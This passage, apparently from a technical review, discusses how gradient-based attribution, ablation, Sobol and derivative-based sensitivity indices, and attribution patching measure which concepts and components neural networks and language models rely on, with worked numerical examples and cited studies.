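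First-order estimates do fail when both factors change. At c = 2 and d = 3, removing either concept lowers y by 6, and so does removing both, but the two estimates add up to −12. Transformers contain many such products. For example, an attention head computes a query vector and a key vector from the residual stream, and their product helps determine how much one position attends to another. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with single numbers in place of vectors. An input of 3 produces a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15, so the score is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the score by 180, but the first-order estimate is 360. The estimate is wrong because the query and key both depend on the same input, so their interaction makes the score a quadratic function of that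 input.

### Redundancy in attention

Redundancy can hide a concept from both gradients and ablation. An attention head gives each position i a score aᵢ, converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, and outputs the weighted average of the positions' values vᵢ:

sᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ)

o = Σᵢ sᵢvᵢ

Suppose two words in a review express the same complaint. Each has a score of 5 and a value of 1, and a third, neutral word has a score of 0 and a value of 0. Removing a word here means excluding it from the softmax, so the remaining weights still add up to 1.

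| Positions kept | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.498, 0.498, 0.003 | 0.997 |
| One complaint and the neutral word | 0.993, 0.007 | 0.993 |
| The neutral word only | 1 | 0 |

Removing one complaint hardly matters because the softmax moves its weight to the other. The gradient is also close to zero:

∂o/∂a₁ = s₁(v₁ − o) = 0.498 × 0.0034 ≈ 0.0017

The output depends almost entirely on the complaints, but a researcher who checked the gradient with single ablations would find that the two agree, and might conclude that the complaints don't matter.

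Second derivatives don't help either, since the cross-derivative for the two scores is only −0.0017. The slope for raising or lowering both scores together is just 0.003, so a direction that covers both positions would not solve the problem. The softmax is saturated as well as redundant, so only a large change to both scores shows the dependence.

The gradient registers what the head copies, since the derivative with respect to the first position's value is 0.498. It misses only one route by which the complaint affects the output, namely whatever makes the head attend to those positions.

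### Changing the backward pass

Edin and colleagues call this redistribution of weight "attention self-repair". They prove that if the output is equally sensitive to the weights of all the positions that receive appreciable attention, the gradients for those positions' scores are close to zero. They looked for such cases among the most influential 1 percent of attention weights in language models and found an average of 65 to 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset, though the exact counts also depend on thresholds they chose for convenience. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

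Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass unchanged and alters three rules in the backward pass:

- It recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which means dividing the scores by 2. This makes the weights more even, so positions with little attention affect the gradient more.
- It treats the scaling factor in normalisation layers as a constant. These layers divide the residual stream by its overall size, so removing one component would otherwise amplify the rest.
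- It halves the gradients that pass through products, which corrects the double counting in the query and key example.

In the example with two complaints, the first change raises the derivative for each score from 0.0017 to between 0.0095 and 0.019, depending on whether the calculation keeps the factor of 1/2 from the temperature. Lowering both scores from 5 to 0 would reduce the output by 0.33. Ordinary gradients predict a drop of 0.017. The modified gradients predict a drop of between 0.09 and 0.19, which is much closer but still too small.

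Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a benchmark for finding which connections in a model produce a behaviour. It covers four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, and tasks that include completing names, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. On one metric, a ranking scores higher if the model still performs well with only the top-ranked connections intact. GIM averaged 2.13 on this metric, compared with 0.93 for attribution patching and 1.56 for the better of two versions with integrated gradients. On a second metric, which uses the sizes of the scores but not their signs, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage on the first metric may come from distinguishing helpful connections from harmful ones.

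GIM also did well at ranking input words by importance, in tests with seven models and six datasets. But the softmax rule, designed for attention self-repair, contributed least. On yes/no questions with Gemma-2-2B, one score measured how far the prediction fell when the top-ranked words were removed. It was 0.59 with all three rules, 0.53 without the softmax rule, 0.37 without the frozen scaling factor and 0.09 without the halving. These results support correcting for interactions in general, but they are weak evidence that attention self-repair is a major source of error.

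GIM is a poor choice for predicting the effect of patching one head. On 12 of 13 tasks in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, it was less accurate than ordinary attribution patching. For GPT-2 on the names task, its error for the most important heads was 55 percent, compared with 18 percent for ordinary attribution patching. This is expected because GIM estimates what would happen if all the interacting scores changed together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that some interventions change only one of them, in which case the ordinary gradient is the right measure.

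### Self-repair across layers

Compensation also occurs between layers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on a different prompt. A later attention layer then often contributed more to the model's preferred answer, and later layers that had been lowering that answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes offset about 70 percent of the drop in the logit. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that an earlier hypothesis had proposed as the cause of such compensation.

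Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They compared the change in the logit with the head's direct effect, the amount the head's own output adds to the logit. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have repaired 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Rescaling in the final normalisation layer made up for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

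Gradient estimates can be correct even when a model self-repairs. Rushing and Nanda describe an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x, so ablating the first lowers the logit by only 0.3x. The gradient through the whole network includes the later component's response, so its slope is 0.3 and it estimates this drop correctly. Only the direct effect, x, is misleading, because it omits that response.

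The gradient gives a wrong estimate when a later component doesn't respond in proportion to its inputs. Suppose that y = max(p, b), where p = 1 is the main component and b = 0.9 is a backup. The slope is 1 for p and 0 for b. Removing p lowers y by only 0.1, not by the estimated 1, and removing b changes nothing, but removing both lowers y by 1. The gradient therefore overstates the effect of removing p and misses b's role as a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) proves that a dormant backup can have exactly the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that the model never uses.

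In the names task, three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small copy the missing name to the output. Ablating all three reduces the logit difference between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Two other heads, which normally lower the logit of the copied name, also compensate by lowering it less. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), these two heads account for 39 percent of the compensation.

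The backups already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, so they were not quite "dormant". In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that compensation is generally a fixed response already present in the intact model. They tested four language models on judging statements true or false. In each model, they identified one or two neurons that accounted for about half of the verdict, then moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation to the one for the opposite statement. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded with a reliable slope, with 52 opposing the neurons and 16 reinforcing them. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three steps predicted those at two intermediate steps with a median error of 9 percent of the response's range.

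If most compensation is this close to linear, gradients already account for most of it. The evidence is limited, since it comes mainly from one task, the responses levelled off when the neurons moved beyond their natural range, and Ahmad and colleagues didn't test how well gradients predict the total effect of an ablation. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule.

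Gradients can also make redundant components look more important than they are individually. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to sort numbers and ranked their components by the gradients of their weights. Ablating some components with large gradients one at a time reduced accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points on average, but ablating them together reduced it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average loss from one component. Each network had about 3.5 such attention heads on average, so adding the individual losses would predict a loss of about 11 points.

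### Taking gradients in two states

Whether a gradient detects an interaction depends on the state in which one computes it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe interactions as logic gates. An AND gate needs both of its inputs, and an OR gate needs only one. Smooth versions of these gates, with c = d = 1, show the difference:

| Output | Slope for c, both present | Slope for c, both absent | Effect of removing c | Effect of removing both |
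|---|---|---|---|---|
| c + d (sum) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| c·d (AND) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| c + d − c·d (OR) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Gradients at the original input miss the OR gate, while gradients at an altered input that lacks both concepts miss the AND gate. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two, which takes about twice as much computation regardless of the number of components. The combination can still miss a concept if the output is flat at both inputs. In the attention example, lowering both scores from 5 to −5 reduces the output from 0.997 to 0.013, but the gradient for each score is below 0.01 at both inputs.

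The effect measured by exact patching also depends on the model's state. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each head of GPT-2 small in both directions on the names task. For the strongest name mover, inserting the original activation into a run on an altered prompt raised the logit difference by 2.58, while inserting the altered activation into the original run lowered it by 0.29. The two directions can also rank heads very differently. Their rank correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, but 0.996 on a grammar task where the two prompts differed by a single word.

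Gong and colleagues tested whether comparing the model before and after removing the name movers can identify the eight backup heads. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. The best gradient-based score from the intact model reached 0.67. The change in a similar gradient score after the removal reached 0.94, as did the change in each head's ablation effect. So gradients can identify these backups once the name movers are gone, but the researcher must already know which heads to remove.

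The list of backups is also questionable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four heads that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, but the effect of another head on the list grew from 0.05 to 0.31 without them.

### Measuring pairs

Joint ablation is the most direct way to measure an interaction. It removes each component separately, then both together, and subtracts the sum of the separate effects from the joint effect. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) gives an example with learned features in Llama-3.2-1B. A feature for words starting with J was too weak on its own to keep. But it interacted positively with a feature for given names, making that feature more reliable, and negatively with a feature for "Jacob", which carries much of the same information.

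When one component feeds another, the effect of removing both can differ from the sum of their separate effects even if the model is linear. For example, if q copies p and the output is q, removing p, q or both lowers the output by the original value of p. The joint effect is then half the sum of the separate effects, as with an AND gate. Two perpendicular concept directions in the same layer can't feed each other, so a difference between their joint effect and the sum shows that later layers combine them nonlinearly.

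A single interaction score can also hide that a pair of components is partly redundant and partly cooperative. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) therefore measures redundancy and cooperation separately for the 45 pairs among ten GPT-2 heads. Three heads that were barely detected by patching one head at a time, including the strongest name mover, had substantial cooperative effects in pairs.

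Integrated Hessians use derivatives instead of ablations. They apply integrated gradients twice, which averages the cross-derivative along the path from a baseline. For y = c·d at c = 2 and d = 3, with a baseline of zero, the output is 6. The method assigns half of this to the interaction and half to the separate concepts, whereas joint ablation assigns all of it to the interaction. *When Attribution Patching Lies* notes that this weighting is deliberate, because the method divides credit rather than predicting the effect of an intervention.

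Shapley interaction values measure the interaction between two components with different subsets of the others present, then average the results, giving each subset size equal weight. This accounts for interactions among larger groups, but averaging can cancel opposite effects. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all the heads outside the known circuit for the names task, the logit difference fell by 1.44 with the circuit intact and rose by 1.08 with the circuit ablated. Weighted equally, the two effects would average to a drop of only 0.18.

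### Reducing the number of runs

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n components, and each pair needs its own joint ablation on every prompt. The 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs. The number of calculations needed to get cross-derivatives for all pairs also grows with n². Exact Shapley interactions require far more calculations, since even 20 components have more than a million subsets.

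One way to reduce the computation is to assume that only a few interactions are large. *SPEX* (2025) treats the output as a function of which parts of the input are present and uses a sparse Fourier transform to recover the largest terms from a limited number of runs. *ProxySPEX* (2025), which aims to reduce the number of runs further, reports that SPEX can handle about 1,000 features, compared with only about 20 for an earlier framework. These methods are less suitable when a behaviour depends on many small interactions.

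Gong and colleagues instead fix one group of components and measure how much every other component's effect changes when that group is removed. In GPT-2 small, with the name movers as the fixed group, this takes 284 ablation conditions for the other 141 heads, compared with 10,296 for all pairs of heads. The change includes interactions of every order between a head and the removed group, but the method doesn't measure them separately. On other groups of heads, the method's scores correlated only weakly with how much repair each head actually performed (average rank correlation 0.12).

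## What do global sensitivity measures show that local gradients miss?

A TCAV score covers a whole class of images, but it only counts the signs of local slopes. In global sensitivity analysis, which engineers use to study simulations, the analyst varies several factors together over their whole range and measures how much of the output's variation is due to each. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) contrasts this with local analysis, which describes a simulation only around one chosen setting of its parameters. In a neural network, the factors can be the strengths of concepts. Varying them over a range can reveal a saturated or redundant concept that has a slope of zero at the original input.

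### First-order and total Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the variance of an output f among factors x₁, …, xₖ that vary independently. They rest on a decomposition of f into terms of increasing size:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The constant f₀ is the average output, and each fᵢ is the effect of one factor, averaged over the others. Each fᵢⱼ is what a pair of factors adds beyond their separate effects, and later terms do the same for larger groups. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2018) gives the conditions that make these terms uncorrelated, so that their variances add up to the variance of f.

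A factor's first-order index is the share of the variance due to its own term. Its total index is the share due to every term that includes it:

Sᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)

Sᵢᵀ = E[Var(f | all factors except xᵢ)] / Var(f)

The first-order index measures how much the output, averaged over the other factors, varies with xᵢ. The total index measures the output's variance as xᵢ changes with the other factors fixed, averaged over those factors' values. As *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) notes, the first-order index never exceeds the total index, and neither exceeds 1. The gap between them comes from xᵢ's interactions with the other factors.

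In the model f = c·d, where c and d are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the slope for c is d. Half the slopes are therefore positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5 and the mean slope is 0. The first-order index of c is also 0, because for any fixed c, the average of c·d over d is 0. For a fixed d, the variance of c·d is d², which averages 1. The variance of f is also 1, so the total index of c is 1. All of the output's variation involves c, but the TCAV score, the mean slope and the first-order index don't show this. Varying a factor over its whole range therefore isn't enough if the analyst averages away the interactions.

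### Morris screening and the mean squared derivative

Total indices usually take many runs of the model to estimate. The Morris method is a less expensive way to find factors that hardly matter. It changes one factor at a time by a fixed amount Δ and computes an elementary effect:

EEᵢ = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, xₖ) − f(x)] / Δ

The analyst starts at a random point and changes each of the k factors in turn, which gives one elementary effect per factor in k + 1 runs. Repeating this from r starting points takes r(k + 1) runs, after which the analyst computes the mean and standard deviation of each factor's effects. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods* (2024) describes a revised score, μ*, which averages absolute values so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. For f = c·d, the elementary effect of c is d for any Δ. Its mean is 0, its standard deviation is 1 and μ* is about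 0.80, so μ* detects the dependence on c that the plain mean misses.

As Δ shrinks to zero, the elementary effect becomes a derivative. Squaring the derivatives and averaging them over the factors' distribution gives the derivative-based global sensitivity measure:

νᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²]

*Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) presents the average squared derivative as a generalisation of the Morris method. For f = c·d, the measure for c is the average of d², which is 1. Unlike Morris screening, it needs no extra passes through the network as the number of concepts grows.

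Anyone who has computed a TCAV score already has the derivatives and can average their squares, as long as they do so before applying the rescaling recommended for α-TCAV.

### A bound that runs one way

The mean squared derivative is useful because it limits how large the total index can be. The limit comes from the Poincaré inequality, which applies to a function g of a single random factor:

Var(g) ≤ C · E[(g′)²]

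In other words, a function whose slopes are small on average can't vary much. The constant C depends on the factor's distribution. It is 1 for a standard normal and 1/π² for a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. To obtain the bound, fix every factor except xᵢ. The output is then a function of xᵢ alone, and the inequality limits its variance. Averaging both sides over the other factors and dividing by Var(f) gives

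Sᵢᵀ ≤ C · νᵢ / Var(f)

An analyst can discard a factor when the upper bound on its total index is small. Roustant and colleagues give 5 percent as an example threshold. For f = c·d, the bound is 1 × 1/1 = 1, which equals the total index.

A large mean squared derivative doesn't show that a factor matters. Take

f = d + 0.01 sin(1000c)

with the same distributions. The slope for c is 10 cos(1000c), and its square averages about 50. But the sine term never moves the output by more than 0.01, and its variance is 0.00005, compared with 1 for d. The bound says only that the share due to c is at most 50, when no share can exceed 1. Ranking the factors by mean squared derivative would put c far above d, whose value is 1.

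For standard normal factors, the mean slope also gives a lower bound. Its square, divided by Var(f), never exceeds the first-order index. The two bounds together show when slopes determine the variance share:

| Function | Positive slopes for c | (Mean slope)² / Var(f) | First-order index of c | Total index of c | Mean squared slope / Var(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2c + d | 100% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
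| c·d | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d + 0.01 sin(1000c) | 50% | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 50 |

The gap between the two bounds is the variance of the slopes divided by the variance of the output. If the slopes are nearly the same everywhere, the bounds almost meet, so there is little reason to compute a Sobol index. If the slopes vary widely, as in the last two rows, the total index could be anywhere from almost 0 to 1.

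Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, survey both kinds of bound and are optimistic that the bounds usually give a good practical estimate of the total index. Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, point out that the upper bound can be too large to be useful. They tighten it by weighting the squared derivatives differently at different values of the factor. In a flood model, the weighted bounds were clearly closer to the true indices.

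The upper bound also fails if the factor's distribution has a gap. Roustant and colleagues give the example of a factor that is always between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. A smooth function can be 0 on the lower interval and 1 on the upper one, and rise only in the gap. Its derivative is zero at every value that occurs, but the factor explains all of the variance. Concepts can easily be distributed like this, since a photograph either shows a zebra's stripes or doesn't. If a network's response changes only between the two groups, the average squared derivative will be zero however many photographs are used.

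### How CRAFT estimates the importance of concepts

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) brought total Sobol indices to concept-based explanation. They argue that TCAV inherits the noise of neural network gradients, which gets worse further from the output. A rapidly oscillating function like the sine example is an extreme case of this noise.

CRAFT finds its own concepts instead of using labelled examples. To explain a class, it collects images that the network assigns to the class, takes random crops of them, and records the crops' activations at one layer. It then approximates the matrix of activations A as a product:

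A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how strongly each concept is present in one crop. No entry in either matrix is negative, so CRAFT builds each activation only by adding concepts. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts per class. For "chain saw", these included the engine, the blade, a human head and a tree trunk.

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies each concept coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, called a mask. A mask of 0 removes the concept, and a mask of 1 leaves it unchanged. CRAFT rebuilds the activation from the masked coefficients, runs the later layers and records the output. It estimates the total index with a formula named after Jansen:

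Sᵢᵀ ≈ average of [f(M) − f(M′)]² / (2 Var(f))

M is a set of random masks, and M′ is the same set with the mask for concept i redrawn. The factor of 2 is needed because the average squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice the variance.

Masks can reveal a saturated concept. If the output is min(c, 1) + d, with c = 2 and d = 1, the slope for c is zero, but masking sometimes takes c below 1, where the output depends on it. The total index is 5/9 for c and 4/9 for d. Masks can also reveal redundancy. If the output is c + d − c·d, with c = d = 1, both slopes are zero and removing either concept alone doesn't change the output. Each concept still has a total index of 4/7, because the masks often weaken both at once. The indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction.

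CRAFT can also give stripes a high importance score when every photograph shows them equally strongly, because it varies each concept between zero and its actual strength instead of relying on differences between photographs.

To test the Sobol ranking, Fel and colleagues removed concepts from 100,000 ImageNet images, starting with the most important, and recorded the predicted class's logit in ResNet50V2. They also started without concepts and added them in the same order. They repeated both tests with five random seeds. The logit fell faster during removal and rose faster during addition with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking. This was also true when they found the concepts with three other methods.

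These results show that the Sobol ranking predicts the effect of removing a concept better than the TCAV ranking does, but they probably don't show that it does so by detecting interactions. CRAFT averages a convolutional network's activations over positions in the image. In ResNet50V2, normally only the final weighted sums follow such an average, so the logit is a linear function of the concepts and there are no interactions to detect. If the TCAV ranking counted the signs of slopes at this layer, every concept would also have scored 0 or 1, and TCAV couldn't have ranked concepts with the same score. A simpler explanation is that the Sobol index accounts for how strongly each concept is present, which a slope doesn't.

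### Concept importance as attribution

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, turned the problem into one that researchers had already studied for pixels. Once an activation is a weighted combination of concept vectors, the later layers compute a function of the concept coefficients:

y = g(u Vᵀ)

Here u lists the coefficients and the columns of V are the concept vectors. Any attribution method for pixels can be applied to u instead. The gradient with respect to uᵢ is the directional derivative that TCAV uses, and random masks on u give the Sobol indices used by CRAFT. Fel and colleagues derived seven more concept methods in this way:

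- Gradient-times-input multiplies each slope by the concept's coefficient.
- Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path from zero.
- Occlusion sets one coefficient to zero and measures the drop in the output.
- RISE averages the output over random masks that leave the concept in place.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over small random changes to the coefficients.
- VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients instead of their average.
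- HSIC measures the statistical dependence between the output and a concept's random mask.

They compared eight methods at four depths of a ResNet50, using ten ImageNet classes. In the deletion test, they set the coefficients to zero in decreasing order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the model's score, with a smaller area being better. The insertion test added concepts to an empty activation. A third test removed random groups of concepts and correlated the change in the output with the sum of the importance scores in each group. The methods generally did better at later layers in all three tests.

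At the penultimate layer, the comparison has an exact answer. Fel and colleagues proved that gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the best possible result on all three tests. The proof depends on linearity. If W now stands for the weights that produce the logit and b for a constant, then

y = Σ uᵢ (vᵢ · W) + b

Each concept contributes its coefficient times a fixed weight, and removing it lowers the logit by that amount, whichever other concepts are present. Removing the concepts with the largest contributions first therefore makes the logit as low as possible at every step. Occlusion measures the contribution directly. Gradient-times-input computes it as a product, and integrated gradients gives the same product because the slope is constant along the path. RISE gives half the contribution plus a number that is the same for every concept, so it ranks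 the concepts in the same order.

The plain gradient is not on the list because it is only the weight, vᵢ · W. Suppose concept A has a coefficient of 0.1 and a weight of 10, and concept B has a coefficient of 5 and a weight of 2. Their contributions are 1 and 10, so with b = 0 the logit starts at 11. A ranks first by gradient, but removing it only lowers the logit to 10, whereas removing B, which ranks first by contribution, lowers it to 1. SmoothGrad has the same problem because averaging a constant gradient leaves it unchanged, and VarGrad gives every concept a score of zero.

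Sobol indices are also missing from the list. For a linear function with independent masks, a concept's total index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of all concepts' squared contributions. A concept that lowers the logit by 3 therefore ranks above one that raises it by 2, but the deletion test should first remove the one that raises it. So at the layer where the theorem holds, multiplying the gradient by the coefficient gives a better deletion ranking than a Sobol index, with far less computation.

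The theorem covers only the penultimate layer. It also defines the best method as the one that best predicts the effect of reducing a concept to zero, so it doesn't show which concepts would matter most if they became slightly stronger. The plain gradient is the right measure for that.

### When the concepts don't add up to the activation

CRAFT and the 2023 tests run the later layers on a reconstructed activation, which leaves out whatever the concepts don't capture. In ResNet50, Fel and colleagues measured a relative reconstruction error of 0.57 (0 would be perfect) for the factorisation that CRAFT uses. A ranking of concepts can therefore be accurate for the reconstruction but misleading for the original network.

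In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens. They took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly, replaced the activations with reconstructions, and ran the final layer again. With CRAFT's concepts, accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100 to 40 percent. Their method, FACE, adds a penalty when the reconstruction changes the network's predictions, and kept accuracy at 100 percent in every class tested. Both methods ranked their concepts with Sobol indices, but for photographs of rabbits, CRAFT's top concept was the head and FACE's was the fur on the body.

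*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by building the concepts into the network. The image classifier passes its activations through a sparse autoencoder and predicts from the reconstruction alone. Its later layers are designed so that each logit is an exact sum of concept contributions, such as 4.3 percent of a "school bus" logit from the colour yellow. *FaCT* reports that these contributions are more faithful than existing approximate measures of importance. But the weights in the sum depend on the input, so removing one concept can change the contributions of the others, and a concept's exact share of the logit need not equal the effect of removing it.

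### Sobol indices inside a language model

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, adapted the Jansen formula to the components of transformers. They measured the difference between the logits of the correct answer and a wrong one, then intervened on one component at the final token in two ways. A swap inserted the component's output from a similar prompt, and a deletion set its output to zero. For each intervention they computed

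average of (original output − changed output)² / (2 × variance of the original output across prompts)

In their interpretation, a component whose index is higher for swaps than for deletion carries specific content, because wrong content does more damage than no content. On factual prompts in GPT-2 small, the first layer's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately, had a swap index 2.3 times its deletion index. It ranked first of 24 components by swaps, but ninth by deletion and thirteenth by a refined version of attribution patching. In one example, the model completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" correctly, but replacing this MLP's output with its output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" from first place to 95th.

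Guo and colleagues then chose the other prompt so that it shared either the subject or the relation, such as "is a citizen of". The MLP's swap index was 0.214 when both the subject and relation differed, 0.172 with the same subject and 0.081 with the same relation. So at this position, the MLP mainly carries information about which relation the prompt asks for. In the attention layer at layer 9, sharing the subject mattered more, which reduced the index from 0.067 to 0.014.

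These ratios are not strictly Sobol indices, because they divide by the natural variation between prompts rather than the variation caused by changing all the components independently. A true index can't exceed 1, so Guo and colleagues treat a higher value as evidence that the intervention has produced activations unlike those the model normally computes. A value below 1 is weaker evidence that the activations are realistic, since an unnatural activation can also leave the output almost unchanged.

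### How many runs the indices need

The Jansen formula needs at least N(k + 1) runs for N sets of masks and k concepts. With the 32 sets used in the 2023 tests and CRAFT's 25 concepts, that is 832 runs of the later layers for one image. This is practical when only a few layers remain, but the number of runs grows with every concept added.

Without a small set of concepts, the computation required grows quickly. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, used 65,536 sample points to get precise indices for a network that predicts diabetes from just eight inputs. The indices did identify useful inputs. Networks trained on four of the most influential ones were about 80 percent accurate, compared with 82.5 percent for the full network and 69 percent for networks trained on the other four. But Miao and Matveev consider the method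 practically impossible for the pixels of large image classifiers.

*Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) scales the calculation to a network's 10,696 weights by estimating only first-order indices. It classifies 209 weights as relevant. The indices above the noise threshold add up to between 0.90 and 1.14, depending on where the threshold is set. First-order indices of independent factors can't add up to more than 1, so noise affects these estimates, and the paper warns against reading the sums as accurate shares of the variance. First-order indices would also miss any weight that matters only through interactions.

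### Ranges, signs and correlated concepts

A Sobol index depends on the chosen input range as well as the model. For the function min(c, 1) + d, with d uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the total index of c is zero if c is uniform between 1 and 2, and 5/9 if it is uniform between 0 and 2. Both values are correct, so a report of the index should state the range. The index also has no sign, because variance doesn't distinguish increases from decreases. To find out whether stripes raise or lower the zebra logit, a researcher still needs a slope or the effect of removing the stripes.

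Correlation between concepts causes more difficulty, because the decomposition of variance assumes independent factors. Suppose that c and d are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and that the output is simply c. Computing the indices from the correlated data gives:

| Measure | c, which the model uses | d, which it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1 | 0.81 |
| Total index | 0.19 | 0 |
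| Shapley effect | 0.595 | 0.405 |

The first-order index gives d credit for predicting c. The total index gives c very little, because c can hardly vary once d is fixed. The Shapley effect is a compromise. It is the average additional variance a factor explains when the factors are added in every possible order. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) restates a theorem by Owen that connects the Shapley effect to Sobol indices. With independent factors, the Shapley effect divides each interaction equally among the factors involved, so c and d would each receive half of the variance of c·d. With correlated factors, the shares still add up to 1, which neither of the other two measures guarantees.

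Shapley effects divide the credit consistently, but they don't measure reliance. In the example, d receives 40 percent of the credit even though changing it would never change the output. The same confounding can mislead a CAV. Varying c and d independently, as CRAFT does with its masks, would correctly assign all the credit to c. But independent masks can also combine concepts in ways that never occur in real images, such as a rabbit's ears without a head, and the network's response to such activations may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Swapping in activations from similar inputs, as Guo and colleagues do, reduces this risk but brings back some of the correlation.

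Researchers can also treat strongly correlated concepts as one factor. *On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions* (Heredia, 2026) extends the derivative-based bounds to groups of factors that depend on each other within a group but not between groups. If red and triangles nearly always appear together, a researcher could use such a bound to show that the pair has little influence, without needing to separate the influence of colour from that of shape.

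## Do gradients predict the effects of patching and ablation in language models?

In language models, researchers mostly use gradients to decide which of many thousands of components to patch or ablate. For this purpose, a gradient has to predict the effect of intervening on a component, which researchers can check by running the intervention, but it doesn't have to measure reliance by itself. Gradients have often predicted the ranking of components and the sign of an effect well, but its size much less well.

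### How attribution patching works

To estimate the effect of patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as the ones about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and computes the gradient of an output score at the original activations. For each component, the researcher subtracts the original activation from the altered one and takes the dot product of this difference with the gradient.

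Suppose an attention head outputs (1, 2) on the original prompt and (0, 4) on the altered one, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.25). The difference between the outputs is (−1, 2), and its dot product with the gradient is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, so patching this head should lower the score by about 1.

The method also scores connections between components by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Researchers use these scores to look for a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out a particular task.

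To combine estimates from many pairs of prompts, researchers often average their absolute values so that effects in opposite directions don't cancel. This discards the sign of each effect, whereas a TCAV score discards the size.

### Why inaccurate estimates could still find circuits

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, tested whether attribution patching could recover circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. The tasks were the names task, completing the documentation of a Python function, and completing a range of years with a later year. They compared it mainly with ACDC, a slower search that patches connections and removes those that hardly affect the output. Attribution patching separated the circuit's connections from the rest better than ACDC on two of the three tasks, and one version of ACDC did better on the third.

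The estimates themselves were poor, explaining only 27 percent of the variance in the exact patching effects on the documentation task (R² = 0.27). Syed and colleagues interpret the best-fit line's slope of 0.53 to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but with an R² of 0.27, that slope implies that the two sets of scores have almost the same spread, so the low slope mainly reflects how weakly they are related. The evidence of overestimation is better for the connections with the most extreme scores. Moving their activations gradually from one prompt's value to the other's changed the output quickly at first and then more slowly, so the gradient at the start overstated the full effect.

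Poor estimates can still rank connections well because most connections hardly matter. Suppose seven of ten connections have no effect and are estimated to have none. The other three have true effects of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, and estimated effects of 1.2, 0.5 and 0.6. R² is only 0.28, but the three largest estimates belong to the three connections that matter. These estimates are good enough to find the circuit, which only requires separating those three connections from the rest.

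Each decision ACDC makes also depends on what it has already removed, so exact measurements don't guarantee a better circuit. The circuits that people found by hand are an imperfect standard, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge. They got better results by using attribution patching to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest.

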